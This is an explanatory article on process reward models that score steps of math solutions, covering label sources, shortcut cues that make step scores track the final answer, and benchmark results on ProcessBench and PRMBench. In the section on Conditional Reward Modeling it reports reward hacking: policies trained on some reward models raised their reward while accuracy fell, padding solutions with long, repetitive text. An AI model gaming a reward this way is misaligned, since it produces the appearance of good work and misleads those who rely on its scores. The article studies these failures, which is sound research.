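# Shortcut Cues Learned by Process Reward Models That Classify Reasoning Steps

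## How step reward models work and how a shortcut can enter

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution one score and learns from whether the final answer is right. Developers use both kinds of model in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N solutions to one problem and developers keep the highest-scoring one, and in reinforcement learning, where the scores become the reward that the language model learns to raise.

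The argument for scoring each step is that language models regularly reach right answers through wrong steps, and that when an answer is wrong, a single score for the whole solution doesn't show where it failed. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, compared the two approaches using step labels from people. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, its PRM picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for an ORM. These figures measure only how often the models picked right answers, and a PRM could do that well while judging steps poorly. Experiments since 2025 have tested this, and many found that PRM scores depend partly on the final answer, or on the number, length or style of the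 steps.

### From text to a probability

Most PRMs in these experiments are step classifiers. A step classifier takes in the problem and the solution up to and including a given step, and outputs the probability that this step is correct, without writing out a check. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, write this as r_t = R(P, s_≤t), where r_t is the score of step t, between 0 and 1, P is the problem, and s_≤t is the steps up to and including t. The problem and all steps before step t form the prefix. Later steps are not part of the input, so changing the last line of a solution cannot alter the score of the first.

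Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe a common construction. They put a special marker after each step. At the marker, the language model has encoded the text so far as a long list of numbers, and a small added network turns that list into just two: l₀ for "incorrect" and l₁ for "correct". A softmax converts the pair into a probability:

p(correct) = exp(l₁) / (exp(l₀) + exp(l₁))

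With l₁ = 2 and l₀ = 0, this gives 0.88. Setting l₁ = 7 and l₀ = 5 gives the same result, because only the difference matters. Other PRMs have no added network and use the language model's ordinary prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). They keep the values for two tokens, drop the rest of the vocabulary and apply the same formula. The code on the model card *dream prm math 7b* does this with "+" and "-". *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose problems include images, uses "Yes" and "No".

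The classifier thus reduces what it has extracted from the text to the difference between two numbers. Training adjusts that difference to lower the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a step labeled "correct" and 0 otherwise. The loss depends only on p and y, and it shrinks as p approaches y. A classifier that in effect recalculates 4 × 8 has the same loss as one that responds to a confident "therefore" on any step where both assign the same probability.

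### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N selection needs one number per solution, so an aggregation rule combines the step scores. Common rules take the minimum, the product, the mean, or only the last step's score.

The model card for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from Alibaba's model team Qwen, has a worked case on which the rules disagree. Neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn, paint a third of them white, put those back, and then add 18 more pink ones. How many more pink than white flamingos are there? The right answer is 24. In the solution on the card, the second step counts the six repainted birds as pink as well as white, and the solution ends with 30. The PRM scores its four steps 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0. Compare an invented solution whose four steps score 0.7 each:

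| Aggregation rule | Flamingo solution | Invented solution |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Last step | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The invented solution scores higher when the step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, while the solution with an obvious error scores higher when using their mean or the last step's score.

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and read the product as the probability that every step is correct. Taking the minimum instead lowered their result by only 0.6 points, and they note that the product slightly penalises long solutions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that the right rule depends on what the scores estimate. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, the product or the minimum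 makes sense. If it is the probability that the whole solution will end in the right answer, the last score already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying counts the same evidence several times. They report that the last score worked best for PRMs of this second type. In their appendix, however, the last score trails the product by 0.1 to 1.8 points for three public PRMs trained this way.

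### Two things a step score can mean

A simple example is to find the change due when a buyer pays for four 8-dollar tickets with a 50-dollar note. The solution has three lines: 4 × 8 = 32; 50 − 32 = 18; the answer is 18.

A high score on the first line might mean that 4 × 8 = 32 is correct and follows from the problem. This is step validity, and it doesn't depend on the final answer. The score might instead mean that a solution with this first line will probably end in 18. In reinforcement learning, this forecast is called the value of a position. Zhang and colleagues insist on separating PRMs, which check the current step, from value models, which predict where it leads. Usage varies, though, and Gadetsky and colleagues point out that some of the literature defines PRMs as value functions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the two apart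 within one model, which outputs a label for each step (valid or not, given the steps before it) and another for the whole solution.

A valid step can have low value, and an invalid step can have high value. On a hard problem, a correct opening may lead to the right answer only one time in ten, because the difficult steps are still ahead. An opening with a careless mistake may still often lead to the right answer if the model that continues it tends to notice the mistake. Value also changes with the model that writes the continuation, which is called the policy. This is Xie and colleagues' main objection to using value as a label, because they hold that the correctness of a step "should be invariant to policy choice". Zhang and colleagues think value is well suited to search, where a program must decide which unfinished solution to extend. Problems arise when this prediction of success is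 treated as a judgment of the reasoning.

### Where the labels come from

PRMs learn from three main sources of step labels, and each lets in some information about the outcome.

People are the most expensive source of step labels. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral means correct but making no progress. In nearly all of the collection, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This saves work and avoids the question of what "correct" means for a step that builds on an error, which Gadetsky and colleagues consider ambiguous. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers saw the correct final answer, to help them avoid misunderstandings, but not a reference solution. The team mostly gave them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had wrong final answers, so only about 14% of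 the solutions end correctly.

Monte Carlo labelling labels steps without human annotators. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate it, a language model completes the solution from that step several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct one. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels from eight completions per step and used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution.

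The remaining source is a language model as judge. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each problem and solution and told it to analyse the paragraphs in order and stop at the first error. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, did much the same for law, biology and other subjects with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and included the right answer in the prompt. Checking by hand, they agreed with the judge on 83% of 30 solutions it had passed and 70% of 60 it had faulted. When they removed both the right answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, agreement fell to 7% and 62%. Some of the judge's apparent skill at finding bad steps probably came from the answer, but the test cannot show how much because they removed the two together.

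The source of the labels matters a good deal for finding errors. Zhang and colleagues trained otherwise similar PRMs on each kind of label and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must locate the first wrong step of a solution or conclude that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The PRM trained on 264,000 human-labeled samples scored 56.5. On a shared set of 860,000 samples, the PRM trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5 and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1. The order reversed in best-of-8 selection, which counts only right answers, with 65.9% for Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% for the judge's and 64.9% for human labels. Those gaps are small, and a plain majority vote among the eight answers beat all three with 66.2%. The judge and Monte Carlo labels can be compared more directly, since the human labels belong to different solutions.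 Still, the reversal is what one would expect if Monte Carlo labels teach a PRM more about answers and less about steps.

### Eight continuations of a wrong step

Suppose the first line of the ticket solution is 4 × 8 = 36, and a language model continues from there eight times. Six continuations use 36 and end with the answer 14. One corrects the product to 32 and ends with 18. Another contains 50 − 36 = 18, a second error that cancels the first. Two of the eight reach the correct answer, so the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1, the same hard label that the correct line 4 × 8 = 32 would get.

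An invalid step can easily get a positive label when one correct continuation is enough to earn it. If each continuation has a chance r of ending correctly, the chance that at least one of N does so is 1 − (1 − r)^N. For N = 8, that is 57% when r = 0.1 and 83% when r = 0.2. For N = 16, as in the data that Li and colleagues use, it is already 81% when r = 0.1. The same rule also mislabels valid steps. If a problem is so hard that only one continuation in ten succeeds, a valid step gets a negative label 43% of the time with N = 8.

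Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels on steps from PRM800K. The two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven language models wrote the continuations. Bigger models were no better. Agreement was 63% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 66% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The researchers then had a language model disqualify every continuation that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step in question. Agreement rose for all seven, but still reached just 67% to 71%, so self-correction explains only part of the noise. Requiring more successful continuations before a step counts as correct does not help either. When Zhang and colleagues raised the cut-off from one eighth to seven eighths, both error-finding and best-of-8 accuracy fell, presumably because a stricter cut-off marks more valid steps in hard problems as wrong.

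Besides noise, Monte Carlo labels are subject to a more systematic effect because they depend only on final answers. A step's content affects its label only by changing the answers that continuations reach. Once a solution has stated its answer, nearly every continuation will repeat it, so the step's label becomes the one an ORM would use for the whole solution. After 50 − 36 = 18, most continuations will report 18, so the false line gets close to eight successes out of eight.

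### Shortcut cues, and edits that expose them

A shortcut cue is a feature that correlates with steps being labelled correct in the training data but does not make a step valid. Under Monte Carlo labelling, the obvious cue is the right final answer. Other cues can enter even when every label is accurate. If the training solutions come from a weak and a strong language model, as in Zhang and colleagues' mixture of models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, typical features of the strong model's prose will appear more often in correct steps. If nearly all solutions contain an error and the labels stop there, a late step is more likely to be the faulty one, because an error that has not yet appeared will usually be in one of the few steps left. A classifier can lower its loss by using any of these cues, and good accuracy on similar data will not reveal that it has done so.

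Editing a solution can show whether a reward model's score tracks validity. A sound score should stay the same after a label-preserving edit, which leaves the solution's correctness unchanged, and fall after a label-changing edit, which makes a valid solution invalid. A score that fails either test depends on something other than validity. The tester has to decide beforehand whether "correctness" refers to the steps or to the answer, because some edits change one but not the other.

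The ticket problem allows five useful variants. The table gives the verdicts of two ideal judges, one that checks whether each line is valid and one that checks only the final answer:

| Variant | Solution | Judge of steps | Judge of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 × 8 = 32; 50 − 32 = 18; answer 18 | every line valid | right |
| Changed answer | 4 × 8 = 32; 50 − 32 = 18; answer 28 | only the last line invalid | wrong |
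| Two errors | 4 × 8 = 36; 50 − 36 = 18; answer 18 | invalid from the first line | right |
| Carried error | 4 × 8 = 36; 50 − 36 = 14; answer 14 | invalid from the first line | wrong |
| Longer wording | "There are four tickets at 8 dollars each, so together they cost four times eight, or 32 dollars"; 50 − 32 = 18; answer 18 | every line valid | right |
| Added restatement | 4 × 8 = 32; "So the tickets cost 32 dollars"; 50 − 32 = 18; answer 18 | every line valid, the new one neutral | right |

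Only the solution with two errors gets opposite verdicts, so it is the best test of what a PRM has learned. A PRM that accepts it is relying on the answer, or at least not checking the sums.

A good judge of steps should reject the line "the answer is 28", because 50 − 32 is not 28, so a lower score after the answer is changed does not by itself show that a PRM is following answers. The first two lines have the same prefixes as before, so their scores must stay exactly the same. If the last line's score then drops far more than the score of a line with a real arithmetic error does, it is reasonable to suspect that the PRM is following answers.

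With the carried error, both judges reject the solution, but they would react to different lines. The judge of steps objects to 4 × 8 = 36. Whether it should also reject 50 − 36 = 14 is a matter of convention, because the subtraction is right and follows from the line above, but 14 dollars is not the change due. Human labellers in PRM800K would mostly never have reached that line. The PRM on Qwen's model card evidently tends to accept lines that follow from an earlier error, since it gave the two lines after the flamingo error 0.98 and 1.0. Under last-step aggregation, such a solution passes.

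Longer wording should move neither judge at all, so any shift in a PRM's score is a direct measure of a cue.

Adding a restatement is close to a label-preserving edit, but whether it preserves the label depends on how neutral steps are counted. Lightman and colleagues count them as correct when they score a solution, and counting them as incorrect lowered their result with the product rule from 78.2% to 77.4%. If neutral steps count as incorrect, the restatement no longer preserves the label. Even if they count as correct, the extra line can change the solution score through arithmetic alone. A new line scored at 0.95 cuts the product by 5%, pulls the mean towards 0.95, and lowers the minimum only if every other line scores above 0.95.

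## Step scores that follow the final answer

When a solution's score is the minimum or the product of its step scores, one low step can decide whether it wins a best-of-N selection. Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team used several public PRMs to score every step of the eight solutions per problem that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had written for best-of-8 selection. They then counted how often the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually states the answer. The share exceeded 40% for four PRMs: Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM. It was far lower for the team's own Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, which have 7 and 72 billion parameters. They conclude that tuning PRMs for best-of-N selection has made them work more like ORMs.

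### How far 40% is from chance

If the lowest score fell on a random step, it would fall on the last step of a T-step solution with probability 1/T. Solutions in the ProcessBench benchmark average between 5.1 and 8.9 steps, depending on how hard the problems are, which puts chance at 11% to 20%. The true baseline is a little higher because short solutions count for more. For example, if half of the solutions have three steps and half have nine, the average is six steps, but chance is 22%, not 17%. ProcessBench also mixes solutions from twelve language models, so this is only a rough guide. Still, 40% is probably at least one and a half times chance, and perhaps three times.

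Both Monte Carlo labelling and tuning on best-of-N accuracy could make step scores follow the final answer. Monte Carlo labels tend to put the first negative label too late. Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong in step 2 and ends in a wrong answer, and that continuations reach the correct answer 20% of the time from step 2, 10% from step 3, 5% from step 4 and never from the finished solution. With eight continuations and hard labels, the first negative label lands on step 2 in only 17% of cases, on step 3 in 36%, on step 4 in 31% and on the last step in 16%. The last step of a wrong solution is always labelled negative. A classifier that fits such labels will give high scores to early errors and low scores to wrong answers. The EurusPRM models are tied even more closely to the outcome, since their developers derived the step rewards from an ORM trained only on labels for whole solutions.

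Best-of-N tuning adds pressure in the same direction. It counts only right answers, so a PRM that reliably gives a low score to the line with a wrong answer does well however it scores the other lines. A stricter PRM can even do worse. If every candidate with the right answer contains a faulty step, a PRM that penalizes those faults may rank a solution with a wrong answer and a less visible mistake above them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing finished models that differ in data, base model and training, so it can't show that the tuning caused the shift.

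The last step can also score lowest for reasons other than a shortcut. In the ticket solution with the carried error (4 × 8 = 36; 50 − 36 = 14; answer 14), a PRM may miss the bad product and react only when the last line gives 14 dollars as the change. Some developers also train PRMs to predict whether all steps so far are correct. On fixed evidence, that probability cannot rise as steps accumulate, so even an excellent judge would usually give its lowest score at the end. The count also leaves out how low the score is. In a flawless solution with scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the last step scores lowest, but this is not evidence of a shortcut.

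Human annotators of ProcessBench found that a large share of first errors come early, within the first four steps on the easier problems. This favours the Qwen team's reading, because a PRM that judged each step separately should often give its lowest score to one of those early steps.

### Right answers with wrong steps

A better test uses solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes such cases along with ordinary ones. Twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families wrote its 3,400 solutions, 400 to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The problems in the last two are mostly at olympiad level. Since models break their text into paragraphs differently, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct re-divide each solution into steps of similar size,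 and dropped the few whose final answer changed in the process. Half of the solutions in each subset end in the right answer.

Experts with doctoral-level mathematics then checked each solution up to the first wrong step, as most labellers in PRM800K did, or certified that there was none. Errors included miscalculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications. Three experts judged each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded the solutions on which three never agreed, about 30% of the total. The experts could see reference solutions because they hesitated too much without them. Even so, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions in the benchmark, so the labels on the hardest problems are the least certain.

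The experts found a wrong step in 521 solutions with right answers. The share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The mix of twelve models is artificial, so these aren't rates for any one model, but every model's rate was higher on harder problems.

Zhang and colleagues ran PRMs on these 521 and reported how often each located the first wrong step. Every public PRM except their own averaged below 50%. This alone doesn't show that right answers caused the low scores, because the same PRMs might do just as badly on flawed solutions with wrong answers. Their other figures let us compare the two groups. Skywork-PRM-7B located the first error in 43.8% of all 594 flawed MATH solutions, or 260. It did so in 25 of the 94 solutions with right answers (27%), which leaves 235 of the 500 with wrong answers (47%).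 The table gives both percentages for seven PRMs, with the one for right answers first in each cell. It omits GSM8K, which has only seven flawed solutions with right answers.

| PRM | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13 / 19 | 14 / 15 | 15 / 14 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27 / 47 | 14 / 19 | 13 / 14 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 26 / 35 | 20 / 25 | 20 / 23 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 28 / 38 | 18 / 28 | 21 / 24 |
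| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (human labels) | 50 / 48 | 32 / 37 | 28 / 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68 / 68 | 48 / 58 | 56 / 55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77 / 74 | 63 / 70 | 64 / 65 |

On MATH, the four PRMs that often gave the last step their lowest score all did worse when the final answer was right, by 6 to 20 points. The other three did not. Only 94 cases had right answers, and Skywork's gap is about four standard errors while the EurusPRM gaps are about two, so I wouldn't put much weight on any gap except Skywork's.

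The pattern is much weaker outside MATH. On Omni-MATH, no PRM has a gap of more than about three points, and the older ones find few errors of any kind. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has a ten-point gap. So the low figures on right-answer cases mostly reflect PRMs that are poor at finding errors in general, and there is a clear extra penalty only on MATH.

The PRM probably missed the error because it is partly forecasting whether the solution will succeed, since a step classifier scores the middle of a solution before it has seen the answer. An error that later cancels out lowers the chance of success less than one that ruins the solution, so a forecaster is more likely to accept it. Errors that leave the answer intact may also be subtler, e.g. a missing justification, and harder for any judge to find. On MATH, though, the PRM trained on human labels found these errors just as often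 as other errors, so subtlety is a less likely explanation there.

Over the whole benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has an F1 score of 73.5 and the 72B version 78.3, against 42.1 for Skywork-PRM-7B and 31.5 for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B. The Qwen scores are still strong for step classifiers. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall result in its comparison, although the paper's own method was 4.2% better on MATH. Language models that write out a check can do better. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 in the original 2024 evaluation. Small differences between papers mean little, because PRMs with continuous scores need a cut-off between right and wrong, and papers choose it differently. Zheng and colleagues used the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) used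 the best one for MATH.

### Keeping only the labels on which two sources agree

The Qwen team's remedy combines Monte Carlo labels with labels from a judge model. Each set of labels marks the first wrong step in a training solution or marks none, and the team keeps the solution only if the two match. This filter kept about 40% of 860,000 samples.

Filtering by agreement works if the two sources make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other, and spreads its mistakes evenly over five wrong options. Both are right 36% of the time, and they agree on the same wrong option about 3% of the time. Filtering would then keep only 39% of the data, but 92% of that would be correct, up from 60%. These numbers are invented, and real mistakes won't be fully independent.

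Zhang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on the 40% of samples left after filtering was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed. They then filtered a set of 3 million samples and kept 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels had done about equally well before filtering, but afterwards hard labels were clearly better on both tests, perhaps because noise had been masking the difference.

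The released models use hard Monte Carlo labels and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The 7B model's F1 score on ProcessBench is 73.5, well above the judge's 61.2, so the PRM did more than copy its judge. But filtering can't explain the whole gain, because on the 860,000 samples it did only as well as the judge's labels, which gave 46.5. A larger dataset or something else in the final recipe must also have helped.

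As a side effect, the filter probably removes many of the examples that would teach a PRM to tell valid steps from right answers. In the ticket solution, two errors cancel (4 × 8 = 36; 50 − 36 = 18; answer 18). An accurate judge marks the first line as wrong, but Monte Carlo labelling with hard labels will often mark every line as correct, and the filter drops the solution because the two sources disagree. In most of the solutions that remain, valid steps and right answers go together, so the shortcut still works on that data. The released models' even results on MATH suggest they learned a good deal about steps anyway. The ten-point gap on OlympiadBench might be an effect of the missing examples, though I don't know of an experiment that tests this.

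The gains on best-of-N selection are much smaller than those on ProcessBench. Across seven test sets, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B picked the right answer 67.6% of the time when choosing from eight solutions by a 7B model. A majority vote scored 66.2%, and the other 7B and 8B PRMs scored 61.6% to 64.9%. When a 72B model wrote the solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 69.9%, slightly below the majority vote's 70.2%.

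Gadetsky and colleagues later ran a best-of-8 comparison on three test sets and found almost no difference between PRMs, which all averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 60.6% and Skywork-PRM-7B averaged 60.8%, although one of them is far better than the other at locating errors. Unlike the Qwen team, Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a PRM can be useful without locating errors well. Both conclusions can be right, depending on whether the user wants right answers or sound solutions.

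### When outcome labels teach a model about steps

An older result points the other way. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a reward model to predict after every step whether the finished solution would have the right answer. On 913 steps from GSM8K solutions, its predictions agreed 77% of the time with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, and 85% of the time with human labels for whether the steps so far were correct.

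They argue that a reward model, which has no answer key, would have to solve the problem internally to judge the answer directly, and that recognising a bad step may be easier. As evidence, they note that choosing among 96 sampled solutions with this model reduced the share of right-answer solutions containing a wrong step to 4.4%, from 11.4% with majority voting. A reward model trained on human step labels got 3.5%. If the outcome-trained model scored only the final answer, it couldn't have distinguished between right-answer solutions. Depending on whether one or both raters had to object, the estimates range from 0.6% to 8.3% for the outcome-trained model and from 0.5% to 6.5% for the other, so the two reward models are hard to tell apart.

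Part of the 85% may arise because early steps are usually correct, even in solutions that later fail. A model that gives most early steps a high score will agree with the step labels and disagree with the outcome labels whenever the solution fails later. But the results were similar for the final step alone, where this effect matters much less.

I think the two studies differ mainly because of the difficulty of their problems. Uesato and colleagues warned that their finding might not carry over to domains where wrong reasoning often leads to right answers. This is rare on GSM8K, where only 3.5% of ProcessBench's right-answer solutions contain errors, so the final answer is a good stand-in for the steps. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On GSM8K, their PRM with Monte Carlo labels had an F1 score of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the one with human labels. On OlympiadBench,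 the scores were 19.4 and 50.7. Outcome labels seem to teach a model about steps as long as right answers mostly come from right steps.

The Qwen team also tested an ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, on ProcessBench by having it score each solution repeatedly, with one more step included each time. It scored 38.9, higher than several models built as PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B. Its much larger size may explain much of the difference, but the result shows that training on outcomes can give a model some ability to find errors.

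### Tying step rewards to the answer on purpose

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) aims to strengthen the link between step scores and the final answer. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Qwen team, argue that this link is too loose in most PRMs. CRM explicitly models how each step changes the chance of a correct answer.

They imagine that a failing solution enters a "wrong state" at some step, after which it can no longer reach the right answer. Call that step z. For each step t, the model predicts h(t), the probability that the wrong state begins at t given that it hasn't begun before:

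h(t) = Pr(z = t | z ≥ t)

The probability that the solution is still on course after step t is then the product of the chances of getting past each step:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

At the last step T, S(T) is the predicted probability of a right answer. Suppose the model assigns h values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 to the three lines of a ticket solution. S then falls from 0.95 to 0.855 to 0.342, and the probability that the wrong state begins on the third line is 0.855 × 0.60 = 0.513.

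CRM combines step scores with the same product that Lightman and colleagues used, but in training it fits the whole product to the outcome. For a solution with the right answer, the loss is −log S(T), which pushes every h(t) down. For a solution with a wrong answer, the loss is −log(1 − S(T)) plus a term −log Pr(z), which trains the model to place the start of the wrong state at the labelled step. The step labels are Monte Carlo labels from the Math-Shepherd data.

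In reinforcement learning, the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), and the total reward is always the log of the predicted chance of a right answer. In the example, the three rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.92, which add up to −1.07, or log 0.342.

CRM's definitions concern reaching the answer, and they treat a right answer as proof that no wrong state occurred. That assumption fails for step validity. The ticket solution has two cancelling errors and the right answer, so training lowers h for the line 4 × 8 = 36 and teaches the model to accept it. Half of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench contain an error, so this would happen often on problems like those.

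In the paper's comparison, CRM is somewhat better at picking right answers than an ORM, a plain PRM and two other methods, PQM and IPRM, all trained on the same data. With reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 128 candidate solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, CRM picked the right answer 56.6% of the time, against 54.6% for the plain PRM and 49.2% for the ORM. With eight candidates, it was slightly behind the plain PRM, at 53.0% against 54.2%. Its lead was clearer in beam search, where a program repeatedly extends the highest-scoring unfinished solutions. It reached 64.1% there with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 samples, against 61.1% for the best of the other methods.

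The paper's own ablation complicates the case for outcome supervision. When the researchers removed the term that uses step labels and kept only the two outcome terms, accuracy with 128 candidates fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% of a majority vote. Using the step labels for 10% of the relevant data raised it to 47.6%. So even a model designed to predict the outcome needed labels showing where solutions go wrong. Those labels don't have to come from Monte Carlo sampling. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) favours steps that move the model towards the known right answer, and reports better error-finding on ProcessBench than with Monte Carlo labels.

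The largest differences appeared in reinforcement learning that did not check final answers. A policy trained on CRM's rewards solved 77.8% of the 500 MATH problems, compared with 71.6% for the plain PRM and 72.0% for PQM. A policy rewarded only for verified right answers reached 76.2%. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, CRM solved 13 (43.3%) and PURE, a rival method that uses the lowest future step reward, solved eight (26.6%), a gap of only five problems. PURE was slightly ahead on another competition, AMC 2023.

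Policies trained with the plain PRM and PQM showed reward hacking. Their reward rose quickly while their accuracy on real problems fell, and they learned to write long, repetitive solutions. This didn't happen with CRM, and the paper attributes the difference to the tight link between steps and outcome.

The difference between CRM and a plain PRM may have a simpler explanation. CRM's step reward is the log of a probability, so it's never above zero, and an extra step can't raise the total. If a plain PRM's step scores are probabilities between 0 and 1 and the training adds them up, every extra step raises the total, which rewards padding. The two differ in both how the reward model is trained and the sign of the reward. Testing a plain PRM with its scores converted to logs would help separate these effects.

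### Changing only the stated answer

None of the experiments above directly measures how much the stated answer affects a step score, because none replaces only the answer and leaves the steps before it alone. PRMBench, a benchmark that plants errors in correct solutions, changes the steps, and a test that keeps only the answer box removes them.

Such a test would be easy to run. It should replace a wrong final answer with the right one, because even a PRM that judges steps correctly would lower its score if a right answer were replaced with a wrong one. Take the ticket solution with the carried error (4 × 8 = 36; 50 − 36 = 14; answer 14) and change only the last line to "the answer is 18". That line now contradicts the one before it, so a PRM that judges the step itself should score it no higher than before. A PRM that follows the final answer would score it higher.

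A second version ending in 17 would be a useful control, because 17 contradicts the previous line just as 18 does but is the wrong answer. If the PRM scores 18 higher than 17, the difference is a fairly clean measure of how much the correct answer raises the score.

The test would also help check Uesato and colleagues' explanation. A PRM without an answer key can prefer 18 to 17 only if it can estimate the answer from the problem. If they're right that estimating the answer is harder than checking steps, the preference should be small on difficult problems and larger on easy ones like this, particularly for PRMs built on models that are good at mathematics.

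## Errors written into correct solutions

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having a language model write errors into correct solutions. This produced thousands of edits that change a step's label, each at a known place.

### How the errors got in

The solutions come from PRM800K, the collection with human step labels. The researchers selected solutions with no wrong steps and gave each to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with the problem, the right answer and a description of one kind of error. GPT-4o could alter steps, add steps or change the question, and it had to list the steps that were now wrong and explain why. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. On average, a case has 13.4 steps, 2.1 of them wrong, and the first wrong one comes around step 8.

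The errors fall into nine categories in three groups. The *simplicity* group contains redundant steps and circular reasoning. In one example, a scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the US, and the question is how many dollars 1,000,000 lire are worth. The original solution computes 1.50 / 1200 = 0.00125 and multiplies by 1,000,000 to get 1,250. The rewritten solution has no false statements, but it does the division twice and later repeats the multiplication.

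The *soundness* group includes false statements, contradictions between steps, rules applied outside the domain where they hold, and false claims made with great confidence. In one problem, the task is to find x³ − 2x + 1 given that x² − x − 1 = 0. The original solution replaces x² with x + 1 and gets 2. The rewritten solution replaces x² with x − 1 at one point and gets 0.

The *sensitivity* group covers missing conditions and wrong steps that look right. One case changes the equation |x − 3| = 5, which has the solutions 8 and −2, to (√(x − 3))² = 5 and keeps both solutions, although −2 would require the square root of −5. The ninth category, also in this group, consists of 165 correct solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ. It tests whether a PRM accepts different routes to the same answer.

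A filter removed rewrites in the wrong format, and five volunteers with bachelor's degrees checked 10% of the cases. They judged more than 92% to be plausible, wrong and of the intended type, and more than 98% to differ from the original. If the unchecked cases are similar, fewer than 500 cases are unsuitable.

The volunteers judged each rewrite as a whole, so they could miss a bad label on a single step. The list of wrong steps in the gelato example mistakenly includes the line "That's the final answer", which is unchanged from the original. The researchers used this example in their prompt to show GPT-4o what to produce.

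### Accuracy on valid and invalid steps

A cut-off turns each step score into "accept" or "reject". PRMScore then averages two F1 scores:

PRMScore = ½ F1(valid) + ½ F1(invalid)

Each F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over individual steps. For invalid steps, precision is the share of rejected steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the model rejects. Song and colleagues don't specify how PRMScore weights the two F1s, but *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical counterpart, weights them equally, and equal weights reproduce the published scores. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has an F1 of 91.5 for valid steps and 39.4 for invalid ones, so its PRMScore is 65.5.

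The first of those numbers is less impressive than it sounds, because about 84% of the steps are valid and a model that accepted every step would also score 91.5 on the valid ones. It would score 0 on the invalid steps, for a PRMScore of about 46. By the same arithmetic, a coin flip would get about 43, not the 50 that Song and colleagues list for random guessing, so their remark that some models do worse than chance is mistaken. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, the lowest-scoring PRM at 47.0, is barely better than accepting every step. Human volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 cases, and the best models, o1-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8.

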